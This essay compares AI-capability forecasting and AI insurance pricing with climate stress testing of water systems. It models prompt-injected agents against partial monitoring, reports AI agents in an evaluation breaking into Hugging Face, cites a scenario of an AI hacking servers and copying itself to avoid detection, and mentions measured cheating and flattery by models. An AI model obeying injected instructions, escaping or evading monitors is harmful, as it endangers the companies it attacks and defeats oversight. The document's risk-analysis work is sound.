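Forecasts have erred in both directions. Those made in 2025 tended to overestimate benchmark scores and underestimate revenue. ryan_greenblatt had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's was a little over two. In 2026, forecasts underestimated capabilities instead. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when she made her forecast. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40. Extending a 4.3-month doubling time from the same starting point would have given about 40 hours.

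The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2027 scenario, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. By early 2026, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation.

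The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Extrapolating recent progress in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. The date was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

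These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them extend the same recent acceleration, and several depend on data from Anthropic. As with the two rainfall datasets for Storm Boris, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. The revision is reasonable if METR's estimate is about right, but the lower end of METR's range would support a much smaller change. Rapid swings in estimates are also normal for models with a fitted trend, as Griffin and colleagues found for British rivers.

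Naam (2026) instead objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the trend measures the wrong thing. He compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. If the factor stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 22 months. A growing gap would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. That should concern anyone who uses time horizons to predict economic effects or accidents at work. It matters less for hacking and similar harms, where an attacker can check whether an attempt succeeded, as METR can with its tasks.

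### How far ahead a fitted trend is useful

Under the rule for rivers, a fitted trend improves a forecast if the true slope is larger than its standard error. The interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time implies a slope of about 0.23 doublings a month, with a standard error of about 0.019. That slope is about 12 times its standard error, compared with just over three times at Manjimup, so leaving the trend out of an AI forecast would be a serious mistake.

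However, the rule assumes that the trend continues. The table applies the earlier error formulas to a three-year series and a forecast 18 months past its end. It gives errors as multiples of the squared error that uncertainty about the slope adds to the extrapolated forecast.

| Forecast | Added error if the trend continues | Added error if the trend stops now |
|---|---|---|
| Hold today's level | 36 | 0.25 |
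| Extrapolate the trend | 1 | 37 |

The two mistakes are about equally harmful, so extrapolation is the better choice if the trend is more likely than not to continue. Whether it will continue depends on what drives it, so more data on past horizons would hardly change that judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, while the November update forecasts that AI will take over more of the research itself. METR has seen no sign of slowing in the series so far.

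Even if the trend does continue, a modest error in the doubling time spreads quickly. Starting from a 12-hour horizon:

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years, in working months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months | × 90 | 6.4 |
| 4.3 months | × 48 | 3.4 |
| 5.1 months | × 26 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | × 11 | 0.8 |

Across the 95% interval for the doubling time, the two-year forecast of the time horizon varies by a factor of 3.4. The starting point is more uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. Uncertainty about the doubling time would take about four years to produce as wide a spread. METR would therefore improve forecasts one or two years ahead more by adding long tasks with measured human times than by refining the trend line.

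A change in the growth rate could be worse than either. If the horizon began to grow 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's low estimate for Anthropic's overall progress, it would grow 153-fold over two years instead of 48-fold. A forecaster who missed the change would be off by a factor of 1.5 after a little over eight months.

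## Stress tests of water systems and of AI risk

A forecast of AI capabilities two years ahead can easily be wrong by a factor of several, and dam planners have a similar problem with rainfall. Engineers usually adjust climate models' projections to the local area, run them through a model of the river and run the result through a model of the dam. The dam may need no changes under one projection and a very expensive redesign under another, and the planner has no good way to choose between them. *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design* (Ray and Brown, 2015) quotes the World Bank's own evaluators, who found that climate models had been "more useful for setting context than for informing investment and policy choices".

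In a stress test, engineers reverse the order by first searching for the changes that would make the system fail, then asking how plausible those changes are.

### Finding the failure line

Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, set out the method in three steps. First, engineers and the people who depend on the system agree on what counts as failure. Engineers then run a model of the system under a wide range of climates, including very unlikely ones, and record which climates cause failure. Finally, they check how many climate projections fall among those climates. Projections come last because even a large set covers only part of what could happen, which makes them a poor tool for discovering risks. They can still help to rank the risks engineers have already found.

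Take a reservoir that meets its town's needs reliably as long as the average inflow is at least 88% of today's. Suppose that each 1% change in rainfall changes the inflow by 2%, and that each degree of warming cuts it by 5% because more water evaporates. As a percentage of today's level,

inflow = 100 + 2 × rainfall change − 5 × warming

| Warming | 10% less rain | 5% less rain | Same rain | 5% more rain | 10% more rain |
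|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 80 (fails) | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 1°C | 75 (fails) | 85 (fails) | 95 | 105 | 115 |
| 2°C | 70 (fails) | 80 (fails) | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 3°C | 65 (fails) | 75 (fails) | 85 (fails) | 95 | 105 |
| 4°C | 60 (fails) | 70 (fails) | 80 (fails) | 90 | 100 |

The failure line runs where the inflow is exactly 88:

rainfall change = 2.5 × warming − 6

Without warming, the town can lose 6% of its rain. With 3°C of warming, it needs 1.5% more rain than today.

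Ten climate projections can then be plotted on the grid. The reservoir fails under two of them: 2°C of warming with 4% less rain, and 3°C with 3% less. It passes under the hottest projection, 3.5°C, because that projection has 7% more rain. It passes narrowly under two others, with inflows of about 90. If all ten projections overstated future rainfall by two percentage points, the reservoir would fail under four. The failure line would not move, because it depends on the reservoir and not on the projections.

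Brown and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified version of the two reservoirs that supply Boston, with a target of meeting demand 95% of the time. They generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows and cut them into 50-year pieces. Average inflow alone explained 98% of the variation in reliability, so they could replace a chain of slow models with one quick formula. Reliability hardly changed over most of the grid but dropped steeply where strong warming came with little extra rain.

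They then plotted 39 projections on the grid. In each of four periods of this century, fewer than 15% fell below the target, though one fell far below it. As in the small example, the projections that failed were not the hottest, so a planner who tested only the most extreme climates could have missed the failures.

The 15% figure comes from counting every projection as equally likely, and Brown and colleagues call such figures subjective weights rather than true probabilities. They also assumed much higher demand than Boston now has and kept year-to-year variation at its historical level. If dry years clustered more, the reservoirs could fail in climates marked safe on the grid.

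### Response surfaces for British rivers

British researchers applied the same reversal to floods. The government had told flood planners to allow for peak flows up to 20% higher on every river. Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues (2010), in *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies*, calculated how the peak flows of two contrasting rivers would respond to a range of climate changes. They then counted the projections for the 2080s that would push flows past the allowance, and found that it covered most but not all of them. They called the approach scenario-neutral because the response surface, which maps climate changes to flood changes, does not depend on any projection. When new climate models appear, an analyst can plot their results on the same surface without running the river model again.

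Prudhomme, Crooks and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change and river flooding*, extended this to 154 British river basins. Since winter and summer rain affect floods differently, they described each rainfall change with two numbers:

change in month t = X₀ + A × cos(2π(t − 1)/12)

X₀ is the average change over the year and A is the strength of the seasonal contrast. With X₀ at zero and A at 20%, January gets 20% more rain and July gets 20% less. They combined 21 values of X₀ with 25 of A and 8 patterns of warming, which gives 4,200 climates. For each one, they altered the historical weather month by month, ran it through a model of the river and recalculated the flood with a 20-year return period.

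The basins fell into nine types. Some absorbed much of the extra rain, while others turned it into proportionally larger floods. Basins of the same type were not clustered in any one part of the country. A single national allowance will therefore protect some places too much and others too little, as Broderick, Murphy and colleagues (2019) also concluded in *Using a scenario-neutral framework to avoid potential maladaptation*.

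The grid changed only monthly rainfall totals, scaling each day's rain in a month by the same factor, so it did not test the effect of shorter, more violent storms. These matter greatly for small rivers that flood within hours.

### A dam in Nepal

The World Bank built decision scaling into a staged procedure, in which a project gets a full stress test only if simpler checks suggest it needs one. *Multidimensional stress test for hydropower investments facing climate, geophysical and financial uncertainty*, by Ray, Bonzanigo and colleagues, applied the procedure to Upper Arun, a proposed 335-megawatt hydropower project in eastern Nepal.

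The stress test covered rainfall from 40% below to 40% above the historical average, and warming of up to 8°C. The project made money under every combination. Its net present value, which is today's value of its future income minus its costs, ranged from about $300 million to $800 million, compared with about $500 million in the historical climate. Warming of up to about 3°C increased the river's flow because it melted more glacier ice.

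Next they varied the construction cost, from the original estimate up to three times as much. The value fell as low as −$600 million, and 40% of the tested futures lost money. The estimated cost was about $450 million, so in the historical climate an overrun of about $500 million, or a final cost of 2.1 times the estimate, eliminates the profit. Hydropower projects in Nepal exceed their budgets by 60% on average, and the cost of one dam tripled.

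The 40% is the share of the futures the researchers chose to test, not the probability of a loss. It would have been much smaller if they had tested costs only up to twice the estimate. The World Bank's *Toward Climate-Resilient hydropower in South Asia* (2016) explains that the tested ranges deliberately go beyond what is plausible so that the test misses no weakness, and argues that the choice of range does not influence the results. The choice does not affect the break-even cost, but it does affect the 40%.

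Ray and colleagues also searched for combinations of conditions that cause losses, using an algorithm common in robust decision making, a method for choosing plans that perform acceptably across many futures. The worst combination for the 335-megawatt design was a doubled cost, a low price for wet-season electricity and a fall in rainfall of more than 30%. The project lost money 82% of the time under all three conditions, but this combination accounted for only 29% of all the losses. No climate projection showed so large a fall in rainfall, but this is weak reassurance because the climate models' average error for past rainfall in the basin was about 50%, while the average change they projected was about 1%.

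The test also compared larger designs. A 2,000-megawatt version lost money in more than half of the runs, compared with about 10% for the original. Regret is how far a design falls short of the best design for a given future, and a 1,000-megawatt version had the smallest maximum regret. That version depends on a higher electricity price, though, so choosing it would mean relying on Nepal being able to sell power to India.

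Ray and colleagues acknowledge that climate may look unimportant partly because they tested changes in averages and not in extreme rainfall. A disaster on another Nepalese river shows a further gap. Shrestha and Vaidya (2026) report that on August 26, 2026 a glacier and the bedrock beneath it collapsed above the Bhotekoshi River. The disaster killed more than 1,250 people in Nepal and Tibet and affected 27 hydropower projects, 15 of them still under construction. A test that varies rainfall and temperature counts melting ice as extra water, and so as extra revenue. The Upper Arun test did allow for damage from earthquakes and landslides, but only by shortening the project's life to as little as 15 years.

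### Simulating months that have not happened

A climate model can simulate far more weather than anyone has recorded, including extremes missing from the record. In January 2014, southeast England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century, and nothing in the earlier observations had indicated that such a month was coming. Cleaning up the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion.

Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, asked whether a model could have anticipated such rainfall. They used a climate model that the UK's Met Office runs forward from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean in each year since 1980. It is run 40 times from each starting date, and each run follows a different but possible course of weather. Together the runs contained 22,400 winter months, over 100 times as many as the observations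 from the same period. They named the method UNSEEN, for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles".

The chances of record rainfall were estimated by counting how often a simulated month beat the observed record. Southeast England has a 7% chance of a record-breaking month in any winter, or about even odds over ten winters. The chance that at least one of four English regions sets a record is 34% a winter. A month as wet as January 2014, with 205 mm of rain, has a chance of just over 1% a year.

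The large sample also narrows the estimate. With only 35 years of data, the monthly rainfall with a 1% annual chance could plausibly be as high as 234 mm. With all the simulations, it is between 205 and 210 mm, and 234 mm has a chance of only about 0.05%. The UK government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

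Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*, name dependence on the model's realism as the chief limitation of this approach. If the model makes storms too weak, running it a million times gives a precise but wrong answer.

Thompson and colleagues tested the model by drawing many samples from it, each as long as the real record, and checking whether the average, spread, lopsidedness and tail weight of the real rainfall fell within the range of the samples. They used only the regions where the model was consistent with the observations. The test is limited because 35 years of observations contain very few of the extreme months that the method is meant to estimate. Thompson and colleagues concede that results from one model may be overconfident, and recommend repeating the analysis with others.

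A better reply is that the alternative, an extreme-value curve fitted to 35 years of rain, is also a model. It extrapolates just as far and contains no physics. A simulated storm comes with pressure maps that a meteorologist can inspect. Some of the simulated extreme Januaries had a pressure pattern that does not usually bring wet weather to Britain, and the short record could hardly have revealed that this pattern can bring extreme rain.

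Older evidence gives a further check. When Thompson and colleagues used rainfall records back to 1880, the 7% fell to 6%. Vorogushyn, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Flood frequency hydrology with a non-stationary, climate-informed weather generator*, simulated weather for Germany and compared the resulting flood estimates for the Ahr with estimates that draw on historical floods. The Ahr flooded disastrously in July 2021 and also had extreme floods in 1804 and 1910, so analysts can compare a simulation with more than the modern record.

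### Scenario models for AI

Analysts have no equations for AI incidents comparable to the physics in a climate model, so they mostly write AI scenarios by hand. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into two parts: laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. They find that most published work on AI does only one of these. Scenario studies tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and don't usually follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Numerical studies mostly report capability scores, which can feed into a risk estimate but don't measure harm.

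Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organization SaferAI, also compared five industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident is. The researchers want the same for AI but accept that strong guarantees are hard to give when a system's behavior comes from training rather than from a design that engineers understand. They therefore call for research on AI systems with provable safety properties. In the meantime, developers can at least use stress tests to state the conditions under which their safeguards fail.

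Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) offers a method for the numerical part. It divides a business process into stages, gives each stage a probability distribution of losses, and replaces a stage's distribution when AI takes over that work. It then simulates the whole process many times, with and without AI. Because data on AI failures are scarce, Perrier starts from the loss distribution of a similar technology, such as conventional warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure.

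The difficulty is choosing ε, which Perrier leaves to expert judgment until data arrive. Turning the question around helps. Suppose that errors in a warehouse cost $100 a day with human workers. With AI they cost $80 on ordinary days, but a disaster costs $50,000. The average daily cost with AI is

(1 − ε) × 80 + ε × 50,000

which equals $100 when ε is about 0.04%, or one disaster every 2,500 days. The company then has to ask only whether disasters are likely to be more frequent than that. Its own records will not answer the question soon, since it would need about 20 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

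Perrier also models the links between failures, which matter most to insurers. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If 600 customers use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, it owes $600 million. An insurer can use such a catastrophe scenario without knowing its probability. If it can pay out only $50 million, it fails when a single fault hits more than 50 customers, so it should find out how many customers depend on each model.

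### A failure line for an AI agent

A company that uses an AI agent could draw a response surface like the one for the reservoir. Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks a month, each made up of n actions. In a share a of those actions, it reads text in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it obeys them 1% of the time. A monitor checks a share c of all actions and stops every harmful one it checks. The expected number of harmful actions each month is then

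10,000 × n × a × 0.01 × (1 − c)

If the company can tolerate one a month, the failure line is

c = 1 − 1/(100 × n × a)

The table shows the share of actions that the monitor has to check.

| Actions per task | Attack in 1 of 10,000 actions | Attack in 1 of 1,000 | Attack in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | 90% |
| 100 | none | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Making tasks ten times longer has the same effect as making attacks ten times more frequent. If the number of actions per task grew as fast as METR's time horizon, doubling every 4.3 months, the company would move down one row about every 14 months.

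Real monitors make mistakes. If this one catches only 95% of the harmful actions it checks, then 5% of them get through even when it checks every action. With an attack in one of every 1,000 actions, the company would cross the line at 200 actions per task, and more checking would not bring it back. It would have to use a model that obeys fewer attacks or give the agent less access.

The company could take task length and attack frequency from its own logs to judge how close it is to the line. The 1% success rate per attack is harder to estimate. In Gray Swan's public competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. The company could tolerate 38 times as many attacks at the lowest rate as at the highest.

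### Checking scenarios against the Hugging Face break-in

A stress test can find only failures that involve the variables its designers chose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the surface for the company's agent, an evaluation without outside attackers has an attack frequency of zero and so appears perfectly safe. The danger came from something the grid did not include, as it did with the glacier in Nepal.

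Published scenarios came closer. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included an AI system that could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped from its developer. Touzet and colleagues, writing seven months before the break-in, cite several scenario studies of cyberattacks. But they note that threat models usually assume an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist group, and recommend evaluations as a source of data for updating risk models. At Hugging Face, the agents were the attackers and the trouble began in an evaluation. The parts of the event had been described in print beforehand, but a published scenario that combined them is harder to find.

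Analysts can find missing combinations by listing the parts of a scenario and crossing them, much as Prudhomme and colleagues crossed rainfall patterns with warming. For example, they could cross three kinds of attacker (an outsider, a customer, the AI itself) with three settings (testing, internal use, public release) and three victims (the developer, a customer, an unrelated company). One of the 27 combinations is an AI system that attacks an unrelated company during testing. However, it is easy to choose the right categories in hindsight.

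Analysts can also learn more from an event by estimating what it would have done elsewhere. Kelder and colleagues describe a study that took the heavy rain of 2021 in central Europe and estimated the damage if it had fallen on various parts of the Netherlands. AI analysts could ask what the same agents would have done to a hospital or a payment network, and whether anyone there would have noticed.

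One break-in shows that the published scenarios were incomplete but not how incomplete they were. To measure that, an independent group could check each new serious incident against the scenarios published before it. If 8 of 20 incidents matched none of them, the best estimate would be that the scenarios miss 40% of serious incidents, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64%. The group would have to set its matching rules in advance, for example by requiring a scenario to name the same kind of attacker, setting and victim as the incident. Otherwise a scenario as vague as "an AI system misuses a computer" would match almost everything.

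## Design standards and insurance when the record stops being a guide

Engineers need a single rainfall figure to size a storm drain and have usually taken it from past storms, just as insurers have usually set the price of a policy from past claims. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes the standard US rainfall estimates, has been working since 2022 on a replacement in which the odds of a given rainfall change with the climate. Insurers have begun to cover AI agents even though they have very few past claims to learn from.

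### A rainfall atlas whose odds move

The current standard, NOAA Atlas 14, gives the rainfall expected for a given location, storm length and annual exceedance probability. Many engineering standards and floodplain regulations refer to it. For each station, NOAA's staff pooled each year's heaviest rainfall with data from similar stations nearby and fitted a generalized extreme-value distribution. They assumed stationarity, so a storm from 1950 counted as much as one from 2010.

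NOAA published the atlas one region at a time, and the estimates differ widely in age. According to NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), those for Arizona and Pennsylvania date from 2004 and those for Texas from 2018, while Oregon and Washington have none. Staff began updating the estimates for Pennsylvania and five other eastern states in July 2022 and expected to finish in summer 2026. They also corrected errors in the rainfall record. When Hurricane Floyd hit Murfreesboro, North Carolina, in 1999, an observer wrote down 11.10 inches of rain, but the archive had 1.10. An error like that can distort the whole tail of the fitted curve.

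Atlas 15 will replace this with two volumes. Perica, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025), in *NOAA Atlas 15 Pilot Technical Report*, describe the method that NOAA tried out in Montana. For the volume based on observations, they let the location and scale parameters rise with global temperature:

μ = a₁ × M × (1 + a₂ × G)

σ = b₁ × M × (1 + b₂ × G)

M is the average annual maximum rainfall at the station and G is the global temperature anomaly. The model keeps the shape parameter constant, as is usual.

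Suppose that when G is zero, a station has a location of 40 mm, a scale of 10 mm and a shape of zero, which makes the 1% storm 86 mm. If a₂ and b₂ are both 0.05 and the planet warms by 1.2°C, the 1% storm grows by 6%, to 91 mm. The chance of a storm of at least 86 mm rises by about 60%, from 1% to 1.6%.

Each station's estimate draws on others within 160 km. Perica and colleagues gave less weight to stations that were farther away, much higher or lower, or on the other side of a mountain ridge. They multiplied the weights for these three factors, so a station with zero weight on any one of them is excluded.

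Volume 1 describes the climate of 2023, so it is an updated stationary model of the kind that did well on altered American rivers. Its estimates would be too low for a culvert that has to last until 2075 if heavy rain keeps intensifying. Volume 2 covers the future by multiplying the Volume 1 estimates by adjustment factors from climate models. If a model simulates 80 mm for a storm today and 92 mm in a warmer climate, the factor is 1.15, and a Volume 1 estimate of 100 mm becomes 115 mm. Using the ratio removes the model's error if the model is too dry by the same proportion in both climates, but it doesn't correct an error in the simulated change.

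Separate volumes also let an engineer who shares Koutsoyiannis's doubts about climate models use only the first volume. The factors depend on the choice of models. Irizarry-Ortiz (2026), in *Development of projected depth-duration-frequency curves for precipitation in Florida*, found median factors from 1.04 to 1.18 for 2020–59, depending on the region, storm length and return period. The paper also found that the geographic pattern varied from one climate dataset to another. At the example station, a factor of 1.04 raises the chance of the old 1% storm to 1.4%, and a factor of 1.18 to 3.7%.

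### What NOAA has released

NOAA published the Montana pilot in September 2024 and took comments until the end of January 2025. The pilot showed that the method could produce estimates for a whole state with varied terrain. Perica and colleagues found that average annual maximum rainfall worked better as a local variable than elevation or total annual rainfall. A more flexible four-parameter distribution brought no notable improvement. NOAA did not put the figures through peer review and warns that the final ones may differ significantly. The pilot stopped at the 1% annual-chance storm, while the full atlas will go to 0.1%, where the choice of distribution matters far more.

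In July 2025, days after floods in Texas killed at least 135 people, the government paused funding for NOAA's Atlas 15 project. ABC 17 News reported that the paused contracts were for Volume 2. Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025) says that funding returned within days. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* describes a delay of about a month, and the Daily Herald reported a stoppage of months. The accounts may differ partly because they count different events as the restart. In late July, WUSF (2025) reported that Kenneth Kunkel, a climate scientist on the project, believed the money was coming back but could not return his team to work until his university had official confirmation.

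The schedule has since slipped. In August 2025, the floodplain managers expected preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states that year. NOAA later moved the date to the beginning of 2026, and then, in its May 2026 progress report, to September. The Montana pilot is the only part of Atlas 15 that NOAA's pages clearly show as released. Public review of the preliminary estimates takes 60 days, so even if NOAA met the September date, the review could have run until late November. Atlas 14 is therefore almost certainly still the national standard in December 2026.

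NOAA may also change how it presents future estimates. The Montana pilot gave them both by level of warming and by decade under two emissions scenarios. In its questionnaire for those reviewers, NOAA lists only warming levels, from 1.5°C to 5°C, and asks whether scenarios would be a useful addition. Without scenarios, an engineer designing for 2060 would have to choose which warming level to assume for that year.

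### How long a rainfall estimate stays current

According to a NOAA flyer, the aim is to update the estimates at least once every ten years. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast heavy rain is changing. If the example station's rainfall grows by 5% per degree and the planet warms by 0.25°C a decade, a storm that had a 1% annual chance would have a 1.1% chance ten years later, a change that would affect few designs.

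Jeremy Porter of First Street, a nonprofit that studies climate risk, told the Daily Herald that the first volume "will be out of date very quickly". First Street's scientists found that the 100-year storm has already become four times as likely in a fifth of the country. At the example station, a fourfold increase would require about 20% more rain, which would take nearly 4°C of warming at 5% per degree. Either heavy rain in those places has grown much faster than that, or the older estimates were too low. One new atlas would correct low estimates, but faster growth would require frequent revisions.

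Congress paid for Atlas 15 with a single appropriation, so nobody has yet funded the update that should follow it. Local rules add further delay, because a better atlas does not change what engineers build until somebody rewrites the rules that cite the old one. In November 2026, Lakewood, Colorado, posted a draft to replace the drainage manual it adopted in 1982, according to Lakewood Together's *Storm drainage update* (2026). Planetizen's *El Niño takes lives, infrastructure as U.S. storm systems prove ill-prepared* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of American culverts are in states with outdated design standards.

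British flood planners dealt with change more simply, by adding a margin to peak flows. The 20% allowance that Prudhomme and colleagues tested applied to every river, though the river basins they studied responded in nine different ways. Griffin and colleagues found that one new year of data could greatly change a nonstationary estimate for British rivers, which is a good reason for caution about anything more elaborate. An agency that adopted such estimates might have to redraw its flood maps repeatedly, sometimes after a single wet winter.

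### AI losses inside older insurance policies

Engineers who use Atlas 14 at least know which assumption they are relying on, but many insurers do not know how much AI risk they have taken on. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in "silent coverage", meaning policies written for other risks, such as cyberattacks or professional mistakes, that neither mention AI nor exclude it. If a company's AI agent gives a customer harmful financial advice, the insurer may have to pay under such a policy, although it never asked about the agent or charged for covering it.

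In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked customers who manage risk better than most, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from the year before, and many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Trout and colleagues consider this prudent because older policies weren't priced for agents that accept open-ended instructions, or for updates that can change thousands of agents at once. But exclusions leave businesses without cover for AI. In another survey, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds would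 pay at least 10% more for it.

An exclusion also has to be enforceable. Suppose a policy excludes losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, and an agent deletes a customer's database. The insurer needs detailed logs to show whether the model, the company's instructions or an attacker was responsible. If the company kept none, the insurer may be unable to enforce the exclusion, and the customer can't know in advance whether the policy will pay.

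### Test scores as a substitute for claims

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance test results as "quasi-actuarial data". An insurer would estimate the expected loss from test results and measured usage, adjust that estimate for the system's design, safeguards and industry, and add a charge for the chance that many customers have losses at the same time.

Suppose an agent will handle 200,000 customer requests in a year. In a test of 2,000 requests, it makes four errors serious enough to cost money, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the insurer should expect 400 such errors a year, and if each costs $250 on average, the expected loss is $100,000. With only four errors in the test, the 95% interval for the expected loss is about $27,000 to $256,000. Testing 20,000 requests instead would narrow the interval to roughly $73,000 to $133,000 if the error rate stayed the same.

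As with the safety tests described earlier, a larger test would not help if customers' requests differ from those in the test, and it could still miss the rare failures that cost millions. Companies will also have a reason to tune their agents to the test once insurers use the score to set premiums. Insurers can check for these problems by comparing predicted losses with actual claims across many policyholders, which would show whether the scores are off by a steady factor or don't predict losses at all.

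Pricing by score is still better than charging everyone the same. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models of similar capability and age, the results varied widely, apparently because the models had different safeguards. If one customer has an expected loss of $50,000 and another has one of $250,000, an insurer who can't tell them apart has to charge both about $150,000. The safer customer declines, and the insurer is left with an expected loss of $250,000 at a price of $150,000.

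Trout and colleagues take encouragement from nuclear power, where insurers priced accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having very little data. They credit the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections. But a reactor changes little from year to year, so last year's inspection remains informative, while an inspection of an AI agent may be out of date after the next model release.

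### Larger losses and shared ones

Incidents have become rarer relative to usage, but Trout and colleagues also see signs that the worst losses are growing. In the well-known case of 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honor. In 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions.

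Some of this growth would occur even if incidents became no more severe on average, because the largest loss tends to be bigger when there are more incidents. If the chance of a loss above a given size is proportional to one divided by that size, as Steinhardt found for catastrophes, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to the number of incidents. Trout and colleagues' incident index rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, so the largest loss should have risen by about that much anyway. The rise from a discounted airfare to tens of millions is far greater. But these are headline cases whose amounts are partly alleged, so they can't establish a trend in severity. A better reason to expect more severe losses is that companies now let agents move money and change databases.

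Severity affects the price of insurance even if the average loss stays the same. An insurer needs modest reserves to cover a group of customers that loses a steady $10 million a year. If the same average comes from a 1% annual chance of losing $1 billion, the insurer must have access to $1 billion, and investors will charge for keeping that money available.

Shared suppliers can produce such a loss. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) provide the models for more than 80% of deployments, so the largest must serve at least 26.7%. If the insurer described earlier, with 1,000 customers and $50 million to pay claims, had customers spread across suppliers in the same proportions as the market, a single fault in the largest supplier's models would lead to at least 267 claims. The insurer would have to limit each customer's cover to about $190,000. Trout and colleagues report that insurers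 now offer limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which they can afford partly because they exclude failures at the model provider.

The danger is reduced because most application developers keep a second provider on standby and model providers patch faults quickly. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in 2025 that flattered users and reinforced their delusions, it withdrew the update within a week. A standby provider protects against an outage, but it can't undo a week of bad advice or protect against a court ruling that expands liability for everyone who deploys AI. No shared fault of this kind has yet caused a major insured loss, so its probability is a matter of judgment. Insurers could at least measure their exposure to it, but Trout and colleagues found nobody who systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on each provider.

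### How often to revise an AI price

An insurer who fixes a policy's price until renewal will collect too little if losses grow in the meantime. The table compares that price with the average loss over the whole period, assuming the price was exactly right at the start.

| What is growing | Time between revisions | Share of expected losses that the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a flood, by 2% a year | 20 years | 81% |
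| | 10 years | 90% |
| AI losses, doubling every four months | 1 year | 30% |
| | 3 months | 76% |
| | 1 month | 92% |

On these assumptions, the price of AI insurance needs revising about once a month to stay as current as a flood estimate that is revised every decade. An ordinary annual policy would cover less than a third of the losses.

Much of the growth in AI losses comes from growth in use, which an insurer can measure. Trout and colleagues recommend that premiums follow the volume of AI use as well as revenue or headcount, with data from the model providers. They note that a company's use often jumps when it moves from a trial to full operation. A price per task adjusts to such growth automatically. If use grows by 350% a year, the rate in their index, a premium based on use at the start of the policy accounts for only 43% of the year's use.

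The insurer must still update the price per task. If harm per use fell by 56% a year, as the index suggests, a price fixed for a year would collect about 1.5 times the losses. If it fell by 12%, as OpenAI's figures suggest, the price would collect about 6% more than the losses. These errors are manageable, and the insurer could refund overcharged customers. A change of model is more serious. Gray Swan's measured cheating rate for Claude Opus 5 was 3.4 times the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, so an insurer should repeat the tests whenever a customer changes models.

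The cost of each failure will be the slowest figure to update, because lawsuits can take months or years to settle. If a case takes two years, insurers learn what a failure cost when AI's time horizon was about one-fiftieth as long as it is at settlement. They therefore can't tell from claims alone whether severity is rising now. They could estimate severity sooner by recording what each agent is allowed to do, such as the largest payment it can make without approval.

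### Who would keep the figures

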